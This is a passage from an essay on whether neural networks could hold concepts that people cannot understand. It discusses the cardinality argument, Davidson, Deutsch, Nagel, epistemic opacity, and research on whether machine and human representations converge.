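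If xeno-representations exist, search bias can explain why nobody has found them, but it is not evidence that they exist. A fairer survey would sample features without regard to how easy they are to label, keep those that affect the model's behaviour, and report the number that people fail to describe.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a network has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. It compares the sizes of two infinite sets:

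1. Let Z be the set of possible internal states at one place in a network, where each state is a list of activations.
2. A property of these states is a subset of Z, namely the set of states that have the property.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, mathematics or computer code. We can put all such strings in one endless list, shortest first, so they are countable. The properties they describe are therefore countable at most.
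4. If activations can take any real value, Z is infinite, and the subsets of an infinite set are uncountable.
5. So some properties have no finite description.

The fourth step follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor, which shows that no list S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on can include all the subsets. For any such list, we can pick a different state for each subset, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and build a new set that contains z₁ exactly when S₁ does not, z₂ exactly when S₂ does not, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list in at least one member, so it is not on the list.

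The mathematics is sound, but it applies to much more than neural networks. If the height of the mercury in a thermometer can take any real value, some sets of heights have no finite description either, yet nobody thinks thermometers draw distinctions beyond human thought. Some sets of human brain states also have no finite description if we represent each state with real numbers, so the argument does not show that machines can draw distinctions that people cannot.

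It also does not apply to any distinction that a network actually computes. Suppose a network separates the states in some set S from all others. The layers that do this, together with a rule for reading off the result, form a program that decides whether any given state belongs to S. The network's weights fit in a finite file, so the program is a finite string. Computer code counts as description under step 3, so S has a finite description. The network therefore never computes a property that is indescribable in this sense. Requiring a candidate to be reproducible leads to the same result, because the procedure for finding it is itself a finite description.

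Pierucci and colleagues say that the argument concerns possible properties, and that only research can establish which of them a trained model represents. They also concede that real networks store activations with limited precision, so Z is finite. If Z has N states, there are 2^N properties, and one could in principle describe any of them by listing its members, which leaves only a difference in the length of descriptions.

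A layer of 4,096 activations, like the one in the retinal network described earlier, has 2^65,536 possible states if each activation takes up 16 bits. That number has 19,729 digits. Recording which states have a given property takes one bit per state. Most properties have no description much shorter than this record, because there are too few short strings to describe them all. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter. The distinctions that a network computes are all among these exceptions, because the network's weights and a short program are enough to specify any of them. If the network has ten billion weights of 16 bits each, they take up 160 billion bits, a number with only 12 digits.

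A description of 160 billion bits would fill about ten million printed pages, far too many for a person to reason with. It therefore remains possible that a network uses a distinction with no accurate description short enough for a person to think with. We cannot determine by counting whether any trained network does. Proving that a particular distinction has no such description would also be hard, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of something, and a shorter one may exist that nobody has found.

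### Fazi on incommensurability

In *Beyond Human* (2021), Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The term comes from Greek mathematics, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits into both a whole number of times. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to successive scientific theories whose concepts do not match.

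Fazi's main example is the recognition of a handwritten zero. A person may see an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scans receives each image as a grid of numbers and detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels. Fazi claims that no human could have formed the representations it uses. She argues that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, which people and machines lack. Those who try to explain AI systems may therefore find nothing that can be translated into human terms.

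The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It compares the machine's raw input with the person's finished perception, but human vision also begins with patterns of light and dark. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who looked inside an image network found that its early layers detected edges, which people can understand, and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Understanding a machine's representations doesn't always require common experience, either. Engineers know exactly what a barcode scanner's internal states stand for, even though it has no experience in common with us.

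Fazi herself draws on Kuhn's distinction between translating a term, which requires an equivalent in another language, and interpreting it, which only requires making it intelligible. Interpretation may be possible even where no equivalent exists. This suggests a more moderate view, in which a network's distinction could match no present human concept and people could still learn it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected the idea of incommensurable conceptual schemes in 1974. According to Fazi (2025) in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, he argued that we have no neutral position from which to judge two schemes incommensurable, and that we cannot recognise something as a language unless we already understand part of it. Fazi replies that Davidson mischaracterised the idea. Kuhn came to treat incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms instead of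 whole languages, and Feyerabend thought that people could overcome it through practice and immersion.

Davidson's objection also raises a difficulty for xeno-representations. By Pierucci and colleagues' definition, a representation has to track some regularity. If researchers can state the regularity, they have described the representation in human terms, but if they can't, it is unclear how they know that it tracks one. A partial answer is that a structure that responds the same way to every rewording of a text, and differently to other texts, must track something about the text, even if nobody can say what. But to run this test, researchers must already understand the texts well enough to know which are rewordings. They could recognise a few foreign distinctions in a model they otherwise largely understood, but if all of a model's distinctions were foreign, it would be hard to tell that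 it represented anything.

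## The view that people can come to understand anything a machine can

The comparison with dogs assumes that thinking, like hearing, has a range, and that each species covers only part of it. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan is among those who doubt this. Apart from limits of memory, a human being can carry out any computation given enough time, whereas extra time does not let an ear hear every pitch. If thinking is a kind of computing, then human thinking has no fixed range.

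As an argument about machines, this runs:

1. Every inference a machine makes is a computation, which is a series of simple steps on symbols.
2. A person with pen, paper and enough time can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can carry out any inference a machine makes.
4. Anyone who can carry out an inference can understand it.
5. So people can understand any inference a machine makes.

The first premise is true of digital computers because of how engineers build them. Language models usually pick the next word partly at random, but a person could do the same by rolling dice.

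The second premise rests on the work of the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine modelled on a clerk doing sums on paper. The machine has a tape of symbols, looks at one symbol at a time, and follows a fixed table of rules. Here is a complete table for one such machine, which starts at the right-hand end of a row of 1s and 0s:

| Symbol it finds | Symbol it writes instead | What it does next |
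|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Moves one place left and looks again |
| 0 | 1 | Stops |
| Blank | 1 | Stops |

Given 1011, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the 0 before them to a 1, and stops with 1100. These are binary for 11 and 12, so the machine has added one, and it will do the same to any other number.

Turing proved that a single machine can do the work of all the others. It reads another machine's table of instructions from its tape and carries them out. A person who can read and follow instructions can do the same. But a programming language in which every loop must repeat a fixed number of times cannot imitate all other languages, however fast the computer that runs it. A system therefore either has this ability, called universality, or lacks it, and systems that have it differ only in speed and memory.

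Humans can follow an arbitrary table of rules and dogs cannot, which is a reason to think that humans are an exception among animals. Dogs' failure to grasp prime numbers therefore may not be evidence about human limits. It also matters little that people have limited memory and paper, because real computers are finite too, and a person imitating one needs only as much paper as the computer has memory.

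### Following the steps and understanding them

Step 4 is the weak point, because being able to compute everything does not mean being able to understand everything. A child could apply the three rules in the table above without finding out that they add one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks Egan's position is mistaken but not stupid, objects that many people could learn to operate a Turing machine but would probably never understand matrix calculus, which deals with rates of change in tables of numbers.

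A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes that in kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic, and could have learned enough about manipulating symbols, to perform any operation a computer performs. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten part of the procedure, he could not have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed that it was missing.

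Someone who understands the machine's table for adding one can do several things that someone who can only follow its rules cannot. She can explain that the machine moves left after a 1 because it is carrying, as in ordinary addition. She can also rebuild the table after losing it, spot a misprint in it, and say what the machine will do with a million 1s without running it. These abilities are useful tests of understanding because they do not depend on a feeling of insight.

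Those who defend universality can reply that understanding must itself be a computation the brain performs, so a person could also carry it out on paper. But the person doing so might not gain the understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. One well-known response is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. Even if that is right, it doesn't help with step 4, because a person who worked through a machine's computation by hand would be part of a system that understood the result, but could still fail to understand it themselves.

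If carrying out the steps is not enough for a person to understand, it is not enough for a computer chip either. So a machine that understands something people don't must organise its computation in a way that lets it do what the person with the table could not, such as apply the result to new cases or notice an error. Whether people can understand the same thing then depends on whether they can acquire that organisation in their own heads, which Turing's theorem does not establish.

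It is hard to determine from experience how much people can learn, because a failure to learn has more than one possible explanation. A pupil who has not learned algebra after twenty hours of tutoring may never be able to understand it, or may need two hundred hours or better lessons.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that any being can explain. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that "people" includes not only humans but any beings elsewhere in the universe that can create explanations. In his view, an AI with this ability would also be a person. It might think much faster than humans, but humans could understand anything it could.

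Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary, so that changing any part of it spoils the rest. One of his examples is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth would account for winter equally well if Demeter were angry instead, or if her daughter were a son. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet leans towards the sun for part of the year. Altering the tilt to suit a local observation would also change what the theory implies about day length and about the seasons in the other hemisphere.

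Someone who merely follows steps has no explanation in this sense, so the simple form of Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to Deutsch's view. Deutsch instead considers two reasons why human brains might be unable to understand some part of reality. If they lack only speed or memory, people can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, that part of reality is inexplicable to us, and Deutsch thinks believing in such things is no better than believing in the supernatural.

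The second half of the dilemma is weak. Prime numbers are inexplicable to dogs but are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike dogs, are universal explainers. But that claim about humans is the point in dispute, so the charge of supernaturalism cannot be used to prove it.

Two commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* identify the gap between Deutsch and Turing. One notes that if universal explanation were the same thing as universal computation, Deutsch would not need to argue for it separately. The other points out that if it is something different, there is no strong reason to believe that people have it, because if there were an explanation no human could think of, no human would have thought of it.

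To get from Turing's result to his own, Deutsch needs at least three further claims. The first is that there is a threshold for explaining, as there is for computing. Turing could prove that his universal machine can imitate every other machine because he had defined exactly what a machine was. Nobody has defined an explainer precisely enough for a similar proof. The second claim is that humans are past this threshold. The growth of science is decent evidence that they can explain a great deal, but it can't show that they can explain everything. The third is that extra speed and memory help the person who is trying to understand. A notebook helps with a shopping list or the intermediate steps of a long division. It is less clear that it helps with an explanation whose parts a person must consider together, because someone who can read only one page at a time may never see how page 3 bears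 on page 40,000.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable scheme?

Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that people could never be justified in saying that another mind has concepts they cannot understand. He does not argue that people can understand everything.

A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories for sorting the experience of a mind, a culture or a period. Davidson links schemes to languages. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers share a scheme, so a completely different scheme would need a language that we could not translate at all. He then asks what would make it a language rather than noise.

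Philosophers have offered two kinds of answer, and Davidson rejects both. The first is that a language organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and nobody would know how to organise the closet itself without touching its contents. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in it, and if we can say which things, the language is already much like our own.

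The second answer is that a language fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so that talk of fitting adds nothing to talk of truth. An alien scheme would then be one that is, in his words, "largely true but not translatable". To see whether this makes sense, he turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who set a test for any theory of truth. For each sentence of the language in question, the theory must yield a statement such as:

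"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence on the left. Davidson concludes that we understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true only through our ability to translate it. If he is right, we cannot make sense of a sentence being "true but not translatable".

Davidson considers whether a chain of translations could lead us to a conceptual scheme we cannot understand. He imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He then asks how we would know that the Saturnians are translating. Even if they told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them correctly. The same doubt would arise if one AI system reported the thoughts of a more advanced one and the report made no sense to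 us. We could not easily tell whether the advanced system had thoughts beyond us or the first system was a bad interpreter.

Davidson allows for smaller failures of translation, but he thinks they make sense only where most translation succeeds. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) He may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If his eyesight is good and the view is clear, the second is more likely. But we can raise the question only because we already take him to be right about the sea, the boat and most other things. To interpret anybody, we have to begin by assuming that most of what they believe is true. After that, we have no principle for deciding whether a remaining difference lies in their concepts or in their beliefs.

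Davidson's argument gives less support to universality than it may appear to. He warns that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same. His argument is about what we could judge, and our being unable to identify a thought beyond us would not guarantee that there is none.

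Researchers studying a machine also have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. The interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker accepts as true, while researchers can test whether a structure in a network is causally active before they can translate it. A follower of Davidson could fairly reply that such a test shows only a useful mechanism, and that calling it a concept requires more. But then the dispute is partly about the word "concept". A mechanism that tracked some important fact, and that nobody could describe, would matter whether or not we called it a concept.

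### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel attacks Davidson's position in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the argument in detail. Nagel takes Davidson to be committed to the view that people like us could conceive of anything that exists, if not now then after suitable learning. He finds this absurdly self-important, given how small a part of the universe we are.

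Nagel asks us to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot conceive some things that other adults can. There could likewise be beings who can conceive things that we never could. If one of the permanent nine-year-olds suspected that there were truths that nobody like him could conceive, he would be right, even though he could not give an example. It would be a mistake to tell him that his suspicion made no sense.

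Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than dogs because they can talk, read, count and follow the table for adding one. With enough paper and patience they could run any program, so they are already universal in Turing's sense. If there are things they could never understand, that universality is not enough for understanding. A defender of Deutsch might reply that they would eventually understand these things if they lived long enough. Nagel stipulates that they would not, which proves nothing about real minds. Still, the case is easy to believe, since adults who can all follow written instructions differ greatly in what they manage to learn.

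Edward thinks that Nagel has explained why his view is intuitive but has not refuted Davidson, because Nagel never discusses the argument from Tarski. He also thinks that Davidson can accept that some things are beyond us. For example, a child who knows the rules of chess might see a player resign. The adults explain how the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow. Further tests show that the child will only ever be able to follow simpler cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts that the child already has, such as kings, moves and checks.

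So a person may have every concept in an explanation and still be unable to understand it. Similarly, we might be able to translate everything superior beings say into English and find that no human could follow the translation. Davidson denies only that other languages can express truths that ours cannot. This claim survives Nagel's objection, but it does not show that nothing is beyond human understanding.

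The child could still check the solution if the adults wrote down the winning answer to every reply. The child would play through each line and confirm that it ends in checkmate. In a mate in four, the losing side gets three replies, so with 30 possible replies each time there would be 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines to check. At a minute per line, eight hours a day, this would take about eight weeks. The child would then know for certain that the mate was there but might have no better idea of why, so a person can know that a conclusion is right without understanding it, even when every step is easy.

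### One word in 4,400 years

The more moderate version of the universality view drops the claim that carrying out a computation amounts to understanding it. It holds only that people can take every kind of step in a machine's inference, and that only size and time keep them from carrying out the whole inference.

Language models show how large this obstacle is. A model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, uses almost every weight in one multiplication and one addition to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). That makes about 14 billion operations per token, not counting some extra work for attention. A person who took ten seconds over each operation would need roughly 4,400 years without sleep to produce one token, and about 1.3 million years to produce an answer of 300 tokens.

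A million people sharing the work perfectly would need about 39 hours per token, and could produce the 300-token answer in about 16 months of working day and night. In practice, they would lose much of the time saved to passing numbers to one another, because each layer of the network is computed from the results of the layer before. They would also make mistakes, and an error in one operation out of a thousand would mean 14 million errors per token. At the end, none of them would know why the model produced those words, because each would have done only some multiplication and addition.

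In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the steps that matter for knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations of things like weather and molecules. He argues that these calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice. Scientists therefore have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

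Humphreys dismisses the answer that people could in principle do everything the computer does. He quotes another philosopher's remark that everything in a simulation could be worked out without a computer, and calls it a fantasy. A forecast must be finished before the weather it describes, so a weather model that took a million years to run would predict nothing. He accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they aim to show that some kind of knowledge is impossible, but he rejects using them to credit scientists with abilities that no scientist will ever have.

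Even unlimited time might not be enough to understand what a machine computes. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. Similarly, the person who spent 4,400 years on one token would need to know which patterns to look for in her pages of numbers.

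In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning. The first comes from company secrecy and the second from a lack of technical training. The third would affect even an expert with full access to the code, because it comes from a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. A spam filter, for instance, may give a small weight to each of several thousand words. Anyone can read the weights, but a person deciding whether an email is a fraud considers what the sender wants, which can't be read from any single weight.

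More time or more people would be enough to understand a machine's computation if the only obstacle were the number of steps. But when the steps are not organised around anything people recognise, someone has to find a better description of them.

### How a limit of this size differs from closure

For the engineers responsible for a model and anyone who has to decide today whether to trust its answer, it makes no difference whether following the computation is impossible or would take until the year 6400. Distinguishing a practical limit from cognitive closure may seem pedantic if the limit lasts as long as the human species.

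A long computation, unlike a cognitively closed subject, may have a short equivalent. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a billion, at ten seconds per addition, would take about 317 years. But the numbers can be paired, the first with the last and the second with the second-last, so that each pair comes to 1,000,000,001. There are 500 million pairs, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000, and a schoolchild can understand this method. Humphreys accepts that something similar could happen in science. He writes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact formula for a model that scientists can now only simulate. This is slightly at odds with his claim that opacity can be essential, since a person who is by nature unable to survey one series of steps may still be able to reach the same result another way. If a subject is cognitively closed to people, no other method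 will help them, because every method requires a concept they cannot form.

People can also test parts of a process that they could never survey as a whole. If one in every hundred of a model's operations is faulty, someone who checks 500 at random has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of finding at least one fault. She would almost certainly miss a single fault among 14 billion operations, so sampling is no substitute for following the whole computation. But it takes less than an hour and a half and gives her some grounds for trust or distrust.

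A short equivalent may not exist. If Wolfram is right that many computations allow no shortcut, some of a model's inferences may have no explanation short enough for anyone to follow. People would then have every concept they needed and still never understand the inference, like the child at the chessboard who knows every rule. This would differ from closure in its cause and in what people could check, but hardly at all in what they could understand.

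## The view that machine and human concepts converge

Machines may have few concepts that are foreign to people, in which case it matters less whether people could learn them. There are three common reasons to expect this. First, machines and people model the same world. Second, some ways of describing that world make it far easier to predict than others, so any good learner should find them. Third, language models learn from text that people wrote, and the words in it already mark many human distinctions.

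John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the idea about prediction into his natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that keeps only the information useful for predicting things far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but collisions soon scramble the details of their movements, so only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, remain useful for predicting anything farther away. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that human concepts are roughly these summaries, and that a wide range of minds will learn the same ones. The idea is convincing for gases, but it is harder to say what the summary would be for a concept like debt or irony.

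The current debate about neural networks began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner would infer the reality that produces them.

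Huh and colleagues suggest several pressures towards convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that must do many tasks. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep very large ones from reaching needlessly odd solutions.

They also prove that convergence would happen in a simplified world made up of separate events. In this world, a network learns to tell pairs of events that occur close together from pairs picked at random. The best solution gives events a and b the similarity

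log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

plus a constant, where P(a) is how common a is overall and P(a | b) is how common it is near b. If lightning makes up 1% of all events but 20% of those near thunder, the similarity is log 20, or about 3. Unrelated events get log 1, which is 0. A network that saw only photographs of the events and one that read only descriptions would arrive at the same similarities, because the frequencies would be the same in both.

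The proof requires every event to have exactly one photograph and one description, with no two events sharing either. Real pictures and sentences do not meet this requirement. Huh and colleagues themselves ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Colour comes closer to the ideal case. Language models trained only on text place colour words at distances that closely match how different the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement by recording which colours occur together in photographs. So a system that has never received an image can learn some of the structure of human colour vision, though the people who wrote its training text could see.

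### How to compare two networks

Researchers cannot compare two networks activation by activation, because the networks may have different numbers of activations, in no particular order. They compare relations between items instead. Suppose an image network processes five photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each item, we note the two others that lie closest to it in each network:

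| Item | Closest in the image network | Closest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | Aeroplane, penguin | Penguin, iceberg | 1 |
| Penguin | Gull, iceberg | Gull, iceberg | 2 |
| Aeroplane | Gull, airport | Gull, airport | 2 |
| Airport | Aeroplane, iceberg | Aeroplane, gull | 1 |
| Iceberg | Penguin, airport | Penguin, gull | 1 |

The networks share seven neighbours out of ten, so their score is 0.7. In general, with n items and k neighbours for each, the score is

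(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two networks. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, which makes 0.7 less impressive than it looks.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image networks that had never processed text. Using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they measured what share of each picture's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that could do more tasks were also more alike.

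### What survives closer measurement

Other measures use every pair of items, not just close neighbours. One of the most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), lists the similarity of every pair in each network, centres both lists, and measures how nearly proportional they are. Such measures should detect whether two networks have the same overall layout.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores can rise even when the networks have no more in common. Coincidental similarities add up when a network has many activations and researchers test it on few items, so wider networks score higher. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to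 get a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their photographs. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

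Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things they place near each other, but not on the distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours.

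Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be whatever other vehicle is there. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, where an image network can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between image and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the overlap between image and language networks held steady. They infer that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the contents of each differently. Captions of up to 500 words did not close the gap.

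Later papers dispute both results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items using the shortest possible total length of links, then compares which links two networks share. Agreement on the links grew with model size even after calibration, but weakened when the lengths also had to match. The paper presents this as evidence of convergence on a global scale. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

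Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger's correction may have removed the trend in CKA, because it calibrates the best of many layer pairs. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend still ran in the same direction. They consider global convergence an open question. They attribute the collapse Koepke found at least partly to comparing networks over ever shorter distances.

Koepke and colleagues had also reported that newer language models no longer become more similar to image networks as they improve. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that they still do if the captions are clean and informative. On one set of detailed captions, a language model's similarity to an image network correlated with its score on a general knowledge test (0.66), but not significantly with its scores on mathematical problems. Pairs of image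 and language networks reached an overlap slightly above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind.

The resemblance between networks is therefore well above chance, but the networks are far from sharing one representation. The resemblance is also strongest where we would expect it even if no deep principle made networks converge, because almost any system that sorts pictures or captions of everyday things will benefit from separating birds from vehicles.

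### Comparing networks with people

None of these scores involves a person, except through the captions. To compare people and networks directly, researchers often use an odd-one-out task, in which a participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the others.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. The pictures showed 1,854 objects. They gave the same task to VGG-16, a network trained to name what is in a photograph. From its activations they calculated which two pictures were most similar, and counted the third as its answer. They then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as how round or how food-related an object is, that would predict the answers. They needed 68 dimensions for people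 and 70 for the network.

Similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 across the human and network dimensions, and the best-matched individual dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, while the network's more often concerned how it looks or mixed the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. On one that looked like "animal", the network gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. The network often gave the same answer as people using different dimensions, so matching behaviour is weak evidence of matching concepts.

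Raters judged six of the network's 70 dimensions unclear (8.57%), along with five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35%). Since some of the dimensions behind people's own judgments are hard to describe, a dimension that is hard to describe is not necessarily foreign to people. However, these figures may understate how much of the network is hard to interpret, because Mahner and colleagues chose a method that favours interpretable dimensions, and the raters found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall.

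In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in Nature in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used the odd-one-out task to find where networks and people disagree. The three pictures in a set came from very different categories, from a single category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority's choice, next to a measure of how well people agreed with one another. Guessing would give 33%.

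| Pictures | Agreement among people | Networks as first trained | After training on human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| From a single category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

The networks were good at recognising when two pictures showed the same kind of thing. They were much worse at picking which two of three unlike things belonged together, and one network did barely better than chance. That network placed lizards near plants and fruit with a similar colour, texture or background. After further training on simulated human judgments, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

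This result gives some support to both sides. The networks had not learned the human hierarchy of categories through ordinary training, which counts against the idea that any good learner will. But they could learn it through retraining, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that in 32 of 40 tests the retrained networks were better at classifying new pictures after seeing one example of each class. Categories like "animal" therefore seem to be useful to machines as well as to people, as Wentworth's hypothesis would predict, even if ordinary training does little to make a network form them.

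If greater ability led to human concepts, the most accurate image networks should also be the most human. For some years, more accurate networks did resemble brains more closely, and Huh and colleagues cited this as evidence of convergence. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that the trend has reversed. They measured how well networks' activations predict the firing of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. Predictions improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks made worse predictions. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version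 of the test, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that most affected a network's answer. Here too the match improved and then declined. The more accurate networks relied increasingly on background textures, watermarks and other things people ignore. People can understand how a watermark serves as a clue, although Linsley and colleagues call the networks' strategies novel and often inscrutable. People ignore watermarks because they are trying to recognise the object, whereas training rewards a network equally for using any clue that works. The divergence can also be avoided, since networks trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do became better at predicting neurons' responses again.

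### A map of smells

English speakers usually describe a smell by naming a source, such as lemon or smoke. Smell is therefore a useful test of whether a network can match human perception where people have few words for what they perceive.

In 2023, Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues described the Principal Odor Map in the journal Science. To make it, they trained a network on about 5,000 molecules to predict, from a molecule's chemical structure, which words people would use for its smell. A trained panel then smelled and rated 400 molecules that were not in the training set. The network's descriptions were closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's were.

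A network that cannot smell can thus learn the structure of human smell well enough to extend it to new cases. But this network was trained to predict people's descriptions, so the map shows that human distinctions between smells can be learned from chemistry, not whether a network would arrive at them without being taught.

### When networks agree on something people lack

Of the three reasons to expect machines to share our concepts, only the influence of human text depends much on anything specific to humans. If the other two are right, capable learners will come to resemble one another because they are all approaching the best way to represent the same world. They would then come to share human concepts only if people also represent the world in close to the best way.

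According to Huh and colleagues, small networks end up with different representations because they cannot compute the best one. By the same argument, if human brains are small in the relevant respect, growing machines could converge on a representation that people do not have and cannot form. Every measure of similarity between networks would rise as this happened. Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that two independently trained systems could arrive at the same distinction even though it has no adequate description in human terms.

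The retinal photographs are a mild case. Korot's and Delavari's teams trained their networks separately, and both networks succeeded where eye specialists had failed. Only the teaching experiment, not the networks' agreement, could show whether people could learn to do the same.

Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do many tasks. They accept that a system built for one task, such as predicting protein structure, may do better with a representation that has little in common with others. They also note that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning. Some of the convergence so far may therefore reflect what people chose to build, in which case it could stop if they chose differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations in several models do not establish that there is a single underlying reality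 for them to represent.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are more likely to match responses in the human brain than features peculiar to one network. If this is true, xeno-representations would be found mostly among the peculiar features, and convergence between networks would be a reason to expect fewer of them.

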